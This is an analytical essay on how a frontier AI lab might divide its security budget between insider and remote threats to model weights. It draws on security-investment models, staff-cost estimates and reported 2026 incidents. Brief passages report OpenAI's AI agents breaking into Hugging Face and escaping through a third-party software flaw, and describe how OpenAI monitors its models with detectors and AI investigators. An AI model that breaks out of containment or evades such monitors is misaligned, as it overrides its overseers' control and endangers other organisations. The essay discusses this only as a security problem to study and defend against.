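| 3 / 5 | 28% | 14% | 17% | 28% |
| 4 / 4 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A switching attacker goes through an insider whenever that route is weaker, regardless of the forecast. Such an attacker has a 40 percent chance of success under the forecast-led split, compared with 20 percent under the even split. If q is the chance that the attacker switches, the chance of success under the forecast-led split is 16 + 24q percent, so that split is better than the even one only if q is less than one in six.

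A lab has other options besides those two. When the chance of switching is exactly one in six, the best split is 3 and 5, which brings the chance of theft down to about 19 percent. The best split moves closer to even as switching becomes more likely, and it is even once the chance of switching reaches three in eight. In the table, moving one unit from defenses against remote attackers to defenses against insiders as a hedge raises the chance of theft by only 1 percentage point if the forecast is right, and lowers it by 12 if the attacker switches.

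The forecast may also be wrong. If attackers never switch but actually use insiders a third of the time, the forecast-led split gives 20 percent, no better than the even split. The risks of switching and of a wrong forecast add up, because both mean more attacks come through insiders than the lab planned for. If the true share is 25 percent, a one-in-nine chance of switching is enough to cancel the advantage of the forecast-led split.

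### Unequal prices and shared controls

Protecting both routes equally can require unequal spending. Suppose a thief has an 80 percent chance of success on either route, and halving that chance costs 3 units on the insider route and 1 on the remote route. Halving each chance twice, to 20 percent, then takes 6 units on insiders and 2 on remote attackers. Someone who saw only this budget would think the lab was much more worried about its own staff than about remote attackers.

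At these prices, a lab that trusts the 20 percent forecast would spend about 3.3 units on insiders and 4.7 on remote attackers. The overall chance of a successful attack would then be about 10 percent if the forecast holds and 37 percent if the attacker switches. Equal protection beats this split only if the chance of switching is above about one in three, and it is the best split only if that chance is above about 69 percent. So if insider defense is the more expensive one, as its dependence on investigators suggests, a lab needs to be much more confident that attackers switch to justify equal protection.

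A control that halves a thief's chance of success on both routes, such as a shorter access list, is worth up to 4 units to this lab. To get the same result without it, the lab would have to spend 2 more units on each route at the original prices, or 3 on one and 1 on the other at the unequal prices. If the lab knew that thieves would come over the network, it would spend nothing on insider defenses, and the control would be worth only 2 units.

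Suppose the control costs 3 units. A lab facing a switching attacker should buy it and split the remaining 5 units evenly, which lowers the chance of theft from 20 percent to about 17. A lab that is certain the attacker will use the remote route should not buy it, because spending all 8 units on external defense lowers the chance to 5 percent, compared with 7 percent if it buys the control. The value of a shared control therefore comes partly from the lab not knowing which route the attacker will use. The control is also worth less if it protects one route better than the other. For example, a control that halves remote theft but cuts insider theft by only a quarter is worth about 2.8 units.

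### How much to spend in total

The example takes the 8 units as given. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, proposed the best-known rule for the size of a security budget. A firm faces a threat with a fixed probability t, a loss of λ dollars if the threat succeeds, and a vulnerability v, the chance that it succeeds with no further spending. Spending z dollars lowers that chance to S(z, v). With L standing for t × λ, the firm chooses z to make this as large as possible:

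(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

The firm stops spending when the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad families of S, the best budget is at most 1/e (about 37 percent) of the expected loss vL.

The same limit holds for the kind of defense in the eight-unit example, where each dollar removes a constant fraction k of the remaining risk, so that S = v × e^(−kz). The best budget is then ln(kvL)/k. As a share of the expected loss vL, this is ln(u)/u, where u = kvL, and it reaches its maximum of 1/e at u = e. If its defenses work this way, a lab that expects to lose $100 million a year to theft should spend at most about $37 million a year on preventing it.

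Gordon and Loeb's limit on security spending, 37 percent of the expected loss, may not apply to some defenses. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* describes a family of defenses that meets all of the original conditions and justifies spending almost 50 percent of the expected loss, or close to 100 percent if one technical condition is relaxed. His examples start from a threat that the firm can eliminate completely by spending enough. Other mathematicians have since proved that the 37 percent limit holds whenever S, the probability of a breach at a given level of spending, is log-convex, as Ebel and Mitra (2022) explain in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*. Roughly, this means that each extra dollar removes a fraction of the remaining risk that never grows as spending rises. A defense that does little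 until the last purchases breaks this condition.

Gordon and Loeb say that their model is not meant for catastrophic losses, and it counts only the firm's own losses. These two assumptions matter more to a frontier lab than the exact percentage. If someone stole a model and used it to attack a power grid, the great harm to the public would never appear in the lab's accounts, so spending 37 percent of the lab's private loss on security could be far too little.

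The model also fixes the probability of the threat. Hardening a firm's servers doesn't change the chance that someone bribes an engineer, so the model can't represent an attacker who switches routes. This leads to advice that would be dangerous for an AI lab. In one of the model's two families of functions, the best budget rises and then falls as vulnerability increases, because a very vulnerable asset is too expensive to protect. A lab that stopped defending its weakest route for that reason would leave it open to any thief who compared the two routes.

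In Ebel and Mitra's model, the defender invests first, and then the attacker decides how many attempts to make, based on what a success is worth and what each attempt costs. Attempts are independent, so the chance that at least one succeeds grows with their number. Under these assumptions, the defender's best budget is generally well above Gordon and Loeb's.

In one of Ebel and Mitra's illustrations, success is worth ten times the cost of an attempt. The attacker gives up only when the chance of success per attempt is below about 9.5 percent. Above that, partial security can attract more effort. As the defender lowers the chance from 75 percent, the attacker makes more attempts, up to a maximum of about 3.7 when the chance is near 24 percent, then fewer as it falls further. If the weights were worth a thousand times the cost of an attempt, the chance would have to fall below about 0.1 percent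 before a rational thief stopped trying. Ebel and Mitra model a single system with one way in, so their work can help a lab decide how much to spend but not how to divide it.

### Defending against someone who is watching

Research on terrorism deals with the split more directly. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier 2005) describes a model that Bier developed with Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson. A defender has two assets, and an attacker can attack only one. The defender invests first, without knowing how much the attacker values each asset. The attacker sees the investments and attacks the asset with the higher expected value to him, which is its value multiplied by the chance that the attack succeeds. Bier notes that the model also applies to two kinds of attack on a single asset. A lab defending against insiders and external attackers faces this version of the problem.

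Every improvement to one defense makes an attack on the other more likely, so a defense can be "too secure". In the eight-unit example, suppose the lab has spent 2 units on insider defenses and 6 on external ones. At equal odds of success, a criminal group finds remote theft three times as attractive as recruiting an employee, because a recruit who gets caught could expose the whole group. Hacking succeeds 10 percent of the time and scores 3 × 10 = 30, while recruiting succeeds 40 percent of the time and scores 40, so the group recruits someone.

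If the lab discards one unit of its external defense and changes nothing else, hacking succeeds 14 percent of the time and scores about 42, so the group goes back to hacking. The chance of theft falls from 40 percent to 14 percent, even though the lab has less defense overall.

No lab should try this, because the lab would have to know the group's preferences almost exactly. Moving the unit to insider defense has the same effect on this group and also protects against others. But the example is a reason to stop short of complete equality, since a group reluctant to recruit succeeds 20 percent of the time against the even split and only 14 percent against 3 and 5. Bier also found that leaving an asset undefended can be best if it is worth much less than the other. That finding doesn't apply well to a lab, because a thief gets the same weights by either route.

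Bier found that a defender should decide centrally how much to invest in defending each route. If a lab's personnel and network teams each defend their own route with their own budget, each can look successful by pushing thieves toward the other's route.

Bier also found that a defender does better when the allocation is public, because defenses can steer an attacker only if he knows about them. Labs keep their allocations secret, and her result isn't a strong reason to publish them, because it depends on an attacker who sees the defenses perfectly and learns nothing from them about what the defender values. The eight-unit example suggests that secrecy helps a lab with uneven defenses a good deal and a lab with even defenses much less. If the attacker can't see the split and picks a route by tossing a coin, his chance of success falls from 40 to 25 percent under the forecast-led split and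 stays at 20 percent under the even split. Both kinds of lab should still hide the details of individual controls.

The model in Shan and Zhuang (2013), *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, comes closest to the example. As in earlier work by the political scientist Robert Powell, the government moves first. With probability q, the terrorist sees the defenses and attacks wherever the expected damage is highest. Otherwise, he chooses targets according to fixed probabilities that ignore the defenses. An attack's chance of success falls exponentially with defensive spending, as in the eight-unit example. Shan and Zhuang applied the model to 47 American urban areas and the $675 million in federal security grants those areas received in 2004.

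They then compared a government that plans for a terrorist who always adapts with one that plans for a terrorist who never does. Planning for adaptation was generally the less harmful mistake, even when the chance of facing a terrorist who doesn't adapt was well over 50 percent. This agrees with the one-in-six threshold, for a similar reason. A defense built for an adaptive attacker is only somewhat inefficient against other attackers, while a defense built around a forecast leaves gaps that an adaptive attacker can use.

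Shan and Zhuang's comparison favors forecasting because their government knows the fixed probabilities exactly, which a lab does not. But their setting also favors game theory more than a lab's would. Expected property losses ranged from $413 million in New York to $0.2 million in Fresno, so planning for adaptation mostly meant protecting the most valuable cities. A lab has only one target, so planning for adaptation means protecting both routes to it. Shan and Zhuang also assume that defense costs the same everywhere, and the unequal prices above show how much that can matter.

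Real controls can't be bought in arbitrary amounts either. In *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment*, Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues (2015) first worked out how best to use each control against an attacker who can choose any target, then searched for the best combination of controls within a fixed budget. They judged each combination by its weakest target. In a case study based on a published list of critical controls, this two-step method gave more security than searching for the best combination alone. A single large game covering every control at once gave poor guarantees.

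They also account for how much each control slows its users down and hurts their morale, and for the chance that users will work around it. The attackers they consider buy ready-made tools and target small and medium-sized firms, so the exact results don't apply to a state that wants a frontier model. But the method still applies, and a lab could use it to choose among RAND's 262 controls if it had a rough estimate of each control's effect on each route.

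### One game with an insider and a hacker in it

All these models treat the routes as separate. *Defense for Advanced Persistent Threat with Inadvertent or Malicious Insider Threats* (Chen, Chen and Hong, 2022) instead puts a defender, a remote attacker and an insider in the same game. The attacker takes over parts of an organization's systems at rate α and the defender recovers them at rate β, so in the long run the attacker holds a share α/(α + β) of them. A malicious insider can sell the attacker information that helps him avoid detection, while a careless insider leaks information unintentionally.

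Chen and colleagues looked for equilibria, combinations of choices that no player would want to change alone. In their model, an insider never does best by selling only part of the information. He sells everything if (β/(α + β))² − q exceeds one half, where q here measures the risk of getting caught, and otherwise sells nothing. This expression grows as β rises, so strengthening the general defense makes the insider more willing to sell. This is a kind of switching, in which the insider's help becomes worth more as breaking in becomes harder. The defender can prevent the sale by raising the risk of getting caught, for instance with more monitoring.

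In one numerical case, α is 0.26, β is 0.84 and the risk is only 0.01. The squared term is about 0.58, so the insider sells. If the other players kept to the same choices, raising the risk to 0.1 would stop him. A modest chance of detection can therefore matter a lot in this model, though the coefficients have no units that a lab could match to actual investigators or cameras.

They also found that malicious insiders leave the defender worse off than careless ones do, but never justify a more active defense. The model fits weight theft badly here because its defender can win back what he has lost, while a lab can't win back a copied file. The defender also chooses one overall level of defense, covering measures such as login checks, network monitoring and staff training, so the model doesn't show how a lab should divide a budget between defenses against insiders and hackers. A lab needs a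 model that lets outsiders and insiders cooperate and gives the defender a separate budget for each, but no published model seems to do both.

### Do thieves really compare routes?

Some terrorists seem to switch to weaker targets. As governments protected official and military targets better, terrorists attacked more businesses and private individuals. In a small example from the AI industry, Cathedral's researchers turned to Anthropic's vendors only after failing against Anthropic's own software, but both routes were remote. Nobody has published a case of a thief who gave up on hacking a lab and recruited an employee instead, or the reverse.

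Many attackers can't switch to the weaker route. Opportunistic employees use the access they already have, and nothing in Linwei Ding's case suggests that he considered hacking Google from outside instead of using his access as an employee. Most criminal gangs abroad can scan a lab's servers but would struggle to place someone in its research team. The attackers with a real choice are mainly states and a few rich organizations, which have both hackers and people who recruit spies.

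A lab should count harm as well as attempts, because a forecast that is right about nearly every attacker can still lead to a poor split. Suppose one serious attempt in ten comes from a state that switches, and the other nine follow the 20 percent forecast. The best split is then about 2.6 units on insiders and 5.4 on remote attackers, still close to the forecast-led one. But if theft by the state would do five times as much harm as theft by anyone else, its attempts make up about 36 percent of the total when weighted by harm, and the best split is almost exactly even.

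Real attackers also see defenses less clearly than the attackers in these models do. A state can read a lab's job advertisements, talk to former employees and probe its network, but it can't easily tell how good the investigators are, so it will sometimes pick the better-defended route by mistake. A persistent attacker can make up for this by trying both. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries each route once succeeds 46 percent of the time against the forecast-led split and 36 percent against the even one. So the even split still does better against an attacker who can't compare the routes but can try both.

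Attackers also need time to switch routes, and probably need more to switch from hacking to using an insider than the reverse. A group that fails to break into the network may need months to find a willing employee or get its own candidate hired, whereas it could start attacking the network the day after failing to recruit an engineer. If so, a lab with weak external defenses is exposed sooner than one with weak insider defenses. This supports spending on external defense first, as long as the lab uses the delay to build its insider defenses.

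A theft may need both a dishonest insider and a successful break-in, because each gets past a barrier that the other can't. Its chance is then the product of the two. In the example, this is 4 percent for every split in the table, because moving a unit from one route to the other lowers one factor by the same ratio as it raises the other. Only the total budget matters against such a plot. But an insider who merely tells a hacker where to look removes a barrier for the hacker, as in the model by Chen and colleagues, and the compromised account does something similar without a dishonest employee. In either case, the lab needs shared controls.

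### What a lab can measure

A lab can't observe how often attackers switch, but it can find out how much its two defenses differ. The most useful numbers are red teams' success rates on each route, which no frontier lab appears to publish. For a fair comparison, a lab would give teams that start with a login and teams that don't the same time, money and task, such as copying a dummy file the size of the weights. It could add teams that start with a vendor's login.

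The raw test results need correcting before they can guide a budget. A team that starts with an employee's login measures what an insider could do, but not how hard it is to find a willing insider. If a thief has a 25 percent chance of recruiting someone with the right access, and that person has a 60 percent chance of getting the weights out, the insider route succeeds 15 percent of the time. A lab that compared the 60 percent with the results of its remote teams would overspend on insider defenses. The lab can't run a realistic test of recruitment, because offering bribes to its own staff would do more damage than the result is worth.

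The remote numbers are probably too low. Contracts usually forbid hired teams from attacking employees' home computers or other companies' products, and two of the best-known break-ins of 2026 went through other companies' software.

Most labs will also run too few exercises to be sure which route is weaker. Suppose a lab runs ten on each route, and the insider teams succeed four times and the remote teams once. These results match the 40 and 10 percent of the forecast-led split. But if the two routes were equally weak, at least four of the five successes would fall on the insider side about 15 percent of the time. A lab can learn more from each exercise by recording how many barriers the team passed, how long each one took and when anyone noticed, as well as whether the team got the file.

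A lab can also use red teams to test whether attackers switch to the weaker route. Each team could start without a login, study the lab from outside for a few weeks, and then choose its own route, with the option of paying for a simulated insider out of its budget. If most teams pick the route that the other exercises found weaker, outsiders can see the gap, and the lab should assume that a state can too. If the teams' choices are unrelated to those results, a forecast is a somewhat safer basis for the split. The test applies only to people like the ones the lab hired, who may think more like hackers than like intelligence officers.

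Testing improves the split only if the lab acts on the results. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, show that repeated testing and repair of an AI system eventually closes every weakness on a fixed list if each round has some minimum chance of finding each open weakness, the defender repairs what the testers find, and later changes don't undo the repairs. With N weaknesses and a minimum chance of ε per round, ln(N/δ)/ε rounds are enough to close them all with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 weaknesses, a 5 percent chance per round and 95 percent confidence, that is 153 rounds.

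Few labs could run 153 full exercises, so they would have to rely on frequent automated checks for much of this testing, and those are better at finding software flaws than at finding a discontented engineer. The condition that repairs last is also harder to meet for insider defenses, because each new hire and each new project grants access that nobody has tested, whereas a patched server stays patched until someone changes it. Majumdar and Chavan had prompts and other attacks on AI systems in mind, but the same difficulty applies to people.

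Their defender can also spend on faster repair after a break-in, and they found that this can shorten an intrusion without making one less likely. For weight theft, speed helps only if the lab acts before the copying finishes. A lab should therefore record in every exercise whether anyone could have stopped the attacking team in time, and count it as a successful theft if the team was caught too late.

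## What each defense costs in staff, research speed and trust

In the eight-unit example, the best split changed a good deal once protection against insiders cost three times as much as protection against remote attackers. No lab has published its actual costs, but it is fairly clear whose time each defense takes. External defense mostly takes engineers' time, and AI can do a growing part of the work. Insider defense takes investigators' and managers' time for as long as the lab has employees, and it can make staff trust the lab less. Shared controls are expensive to build and then take a little of each researcher's time every day.

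### Automated limits and human checks

Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, distinguishes two ways to enforce a security rule. A company can mostly rely on code to stop outsiders. For example, nothing a Facebook user types into a post should reveal a stranger's private messages, and no employee has to check. The company's own engineers need much broader access, so it relies on code review and second approvals, which take more staff time with every new employee and every sensitive action.

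OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* suggests how far a lab can automate external defense. It describes a sprint in which more than 250 people, working with AI agents, looked for flaws in over 100 service areas. The agents wrote all the patches, and OpenAI rolled back 0.53 percent of the fixes. After the agents tested suspected flaws on running copies of the systems, the false-positive rate was 0.81 percent. By contrast, nearly every alarm was false in the earlier example of monitoring a whole workforce.

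OpenAI sells these agents and chose which figures to publish. The agents reproduced only 19.5 percent of the suspected flaws, and working copies of the systems were hard to set up, which limited the testing. People still reviewed important changes and decided who should fix a flaw when ownership was unclear. The company put the sprint ahead of everything except critical business operations, so other work presumably had to wait.

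Outside testers cost money but use less staff time. In November 2026 OpenAI more than quadrupled its rewards for reports of critical flaws. It now pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional report, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). That is probably less than it pays a senior engineer in a year, but its staff still have to check each report.

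Insider defense offers fewer savings of this kind, because people do most of the work after an alarm and the lab has to vet every new hire. Mistakes are also harder to undo than a bad patch, since an honest employee accused of theft may never trust the lab again. Researchers also have to fill in disclosure forms and explain unusual downloads.

Shared controls need a lot of engineering before they protect anything. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused every research-cluster run of its frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August many training and evaluation jobs for its Astra model were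 still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI built these controls to contain AI models, but the isolated networks would also obstruct a thief trying to send weights out of the same clusters.

Once such controls are working, they add small delays to daily work, such as when a researcher logs in to a separate network or waits for a colleague to approve a request. Each delay is easy to dismiss, and security budgets don't include it.

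### Putting lost time on the same scale as money

A security step that takes each of 200 researchers 15 minutes a day uses 50 hours of their time daily, about the work of six full-time staff. If each researcher costs the lab $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, the step costs about $3.1 million a year.

The same method works for any control. The workloads in this table are invented, and a full-time year is 220 days of eight hours.

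| Task | Kind | Who spends the time | Workload in a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing patches written by AI | External | Engineers | 2,000 patches at 30 minutes | 0.6 |
| Investigating alarms about staff | Insider | Analysts | 2,600 alarms at 2 hours | 3.0 |
| Reviewing who has access to what | Insider | Managers | 300 managers at 12 hours | 2.0 |
| Approving work on the weights | Shared | Requesters and approvers | 6,600 requests at 40 minutes | 2.5 |
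| Logging in to an isolated network | Shared | Researchers | 200 people at 15 minutes a day | 6.3 |

In this example, logging in takes twice as much staff time as investigating all the alarms, but only the analysts' time appears in the security team's budget. If only 50 of the 200 researchers need the isolated network, the lab could let the others work elsewhere and cut login time from the equivalent of 6.3 full-time staff to 1.6.

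Hours of work are an imperfect measure of delay. A researcher waiting for an approval can often do something else, so the loss may be smaller than the wait. It may also be much larger, for example if the approver has gone home and an experiment that needs expensive chips can't start until morning.

For a lab racing its rivals, the delay to its next model may matter more than the salaries. Fifteen minutes lost to slow logins is about 3 percent of an eight-hour day. If progress depended only on researchers' hours, a year's work would take about 12 days longer. That is close to the two-week pause OpenAI made in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that uses rewards, on the models it was preparing to deploy in the summer of 2026. Progress also depends on computing power, which slow logins don't reduce, so the real delay is probably shorter.

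### What labs have paid

OpenAI tightened its security in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model. According to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, it introduced fingerprint scans, developed some models in isolated, offline environments, and "tented" its sensitive projects so that only people formally admitted to a project could see or discuss it. The tents kept even senior staff out of one another's projects, which frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Nobody has published an estimate of how much time teams lost.

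A lab can choose a defense that doesn't address the threat it faces. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model to imitate another model's answers. Tenting, or restricting access to projects inside the company, would not prevent this, but it does protect ideas that a rival can't learn from the answers.

In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring of AI models would use extra computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference (running of models) that it monitors, though it says the figure varies a lot from job to job. With a fixed number of chips, the lab could do about 17 percent less of the monitored work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the system covers all training and evaluation with tools for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of the stronger Astra.

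This largely automated system still needs people. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to more powerful AI investigators. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A false alarm can therefore take up an analyst's time and interrupt an experiment.

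*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack, its new monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This one result suggests what OpenAI gets for its money, but catching a known attack is easier than catching a new one. The method would also work less well on employees, because the system can inspect a model's internal activity and written reasoning, which a lab can't do with an engineer.

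Labs have also moved staff, as OpenAI reportedly did with a quarter of its production engineers. Anthropic announced at the end of August 2026 that it was seconding 150 product engineers to work primarily on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. That is almost 3 percent of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees as of October, but the loss to its products is probably proportionally larger because all 150 came from product teams.

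None of these figures shows what share goes to insider defense. The monitoring covers AI models, and neither company has said how many of the reassigned engineers work on threats from staff. Few probably do, because a product engineer can fix flaws, isolate a network or write better logging software within days of changing teams, but would need training to interview a colleague about missing files. In an emergency, a lab can quickly add external defenses and shared controls, but it will have trained investigators only if it started hiring them earlier.

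### Openness and speed

The sharpest disagreement about these costs is over how much employees should be able to see. Reuters's sources thought OpenAI's shared code repository let staff see too much, while defenders of openness point out that researchers find useful ideas in one another's work.

Openness also makes successful attacks from outside more damaging. A Reuters story published by NDTV describes an intruder who hacked into OpenAI in 2023 and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI says the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, which suggests that staff had been discussing valuable technical details where every employee could read them.

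Will DePue wrote that AI leaders can't give up speed for security, though he was describing their priorities, not defending them. He still has a point, because a lab that slows down on its own gives rivals time to catch up. OpenAI says its priorities have changed. Gold reports in *OpenAI is hardening AI testing and training in light of hacking incidents* that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, told reporters in August that the company would meet higher safety standards even when doing so slowed its development. The pauses that summer are some evidence that she meant it.

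The reply to DePue's argument is that a theft does more harm than the delay, since a thief can gain in a day what took the lab a year. But a control slows the lab even if no theft would ever have happened. Suppose a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, and a control uses up 12 days of that lead each year. Counting only the lead, the control is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least 12/182, or almost 7 percentage points, which few controls are likely to do. A control that takes one day a year needs to lower the chance by only about half a point, which is much more plausible.

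This calculation understates the case for security because it leaves out the harm a stolen model could do to the public and assumes that rivals don't slow down too. If every frontier lab had to adopt the same control, each would lose about the same amount of time, and the gaps between them would hardly change. DePue's argument is therefore strongest against measures that one lab takes alone.

Skipping security work can also cause delay. In an October letter to OpenAI, twenty US House Democrats wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had also not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where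 researchers test models. OpenAI says it now does.

After the attack, the company stopped far more work than better monitoring would have delayed. The earlier decision still may not have been a mistake, because the agents escaped partly through an unknown flaw in another company's software, and nobody knows whether more monitoring would have stopped them. The lawmakers are also critics of the company, and they took their account of the executives' reply from the New York Times. Even so, a lab that counts the hours it loses to controls should also count the time it would lose after a breach.

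Some of the dispute disappears if a lab treats its weights and its ideas separately. Most researchers can do without a copy of the weights, so locking them down limits conversation little. Protecting ideas is a greater burden, which rises steeply with the attacker's ability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the two lowest levels of protection for ideas mostly extend what ordinary companies already do. The two highest could require isolated buildings and limits on remote work, and might take years to prepare.

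Locked model interfaces may hinder safety researchers more than their colleagues. Much of safety research consists of experimenting with the strongest available model, which requires more freedom than these interfaces usually allow. When OpenAI rebuilt its research environments, it moved safety and alignment work into them first, which at least shortened the interruption to that work.

### Suspicion by nationality

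Labs defend against insiders partly because of foreign states, so a lab may be tempted to watch employees from particular countries. A large share of Silicon Valley's technical staff is of Asian descent, and City AM reported in 2025 that OpenAI's tighter security came amid growing concern about xenophobia in the industry. No published evidence shows that a frontier lab chooses which employees to monitor based on nationality. Employees can still feel under suspicion if colleagues mostly mention one country when they talk about espionage.

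Choosing whom to watch by nationality is unfair and a poor way to find thieves. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees from countries it worries about and 4,000 others, with one thief in each group. A person in the smaller group is then four times as likely to be a thief, but a lab that watches only that group misses one of the two thieves and puts 999 honest people under suspicion. Some of them will leave, and researchers with their skills can easily find work at a rival.

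A lab can avoid most of this harm by basing how closely it checks people on what they can access. Everyone who can copy the weights would get the same close scrutiny, and engineers who can't access them would get much less, regardless of nationality. This rule also covers citizens whom a foreign government recruits.

### Whistleblowers and the October dismissals

Monitoring that finds thieves can also find whistleblowers. An employee who sends internal documents to a regulator may leave the same traces as one who sends them to a competitor, and an investigator has to decide which it was. Even if the investigator always decides correctly, employees who know the company can see their messages may stop reporting problems.

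Losing employees' trust can weaken the insider defense itself, because colleagues' reports are one of its best sources of information. Suppose monitoring catches 50 percent of thieves and colleagues' reports independently catch 30 percent. Together they catch 65 percent. If stricter monitoring raises the first figure to 60 percent but makes people half as likely to report, cutting the second to 15 percent, the total is 66 percent. The lab has then paid for more monitoring and lost a good deal of trust to gain one percentage point.

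OpenAI's dismissal of three employees is a concrete example of this problem. The company said on October 1, 2026, that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). The three employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had all recently written in public about the dangers of AI.

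OpenAI had been looking for the source of a leak about the design of its models. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal story, security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

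OpenAI's research leaders say the investigation found a significant breach of trust that goes beyond what the researchers have described. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that they also say the company encourages internal debate about safety and does not fire people for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

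The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and that OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says he was the company's main technical contact with METR and that talking to it was his job. Balesni says OpenAI authorized him to speak with Greenblatt about a safety proposal, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

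Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. If Wang did make that request, a routine access review would have removed the permission and one source of the dispute.

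Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, accepts that OpenAI may have legal or ethical reasons for withholding it, but says that most outside commentators believe the researchers because of the company's record. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the 2023 memo about Chinese infiltration and says OpenAI later used a pretext to fire him for taking security concerns to the board. Even if these suspicions are wrong, employees who believe that warning the board about espionage can get them fired will give fewer warnings.

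Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But the fear would be reasonable under either account of the dismissals, because employees don't know exactly what the three did wrong and can't be sure they won't do the same. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer their questions by November 13.

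Clear rules would reduce this fear with few drawbacks. The researchers asked OpenAI to specify how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Anthropic has done something similar in its agreement to give METR staff access much like an employee's. It told its own staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models, that carry a high risk of leaking. With a rule like that, employees don't have to guess what they may share, and investigators can more easily tell a violation from a permitted conversation.

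In the October dispute, OpenAI was investigating a leak about how it designs its models, which led its investigators to look at private phones. Neither side has said that the dispute involved model weights. A program that only guards against the theft of weights should damage trust much less than one that also tries to keep ideas from leaving, because it can leave most employees alone.
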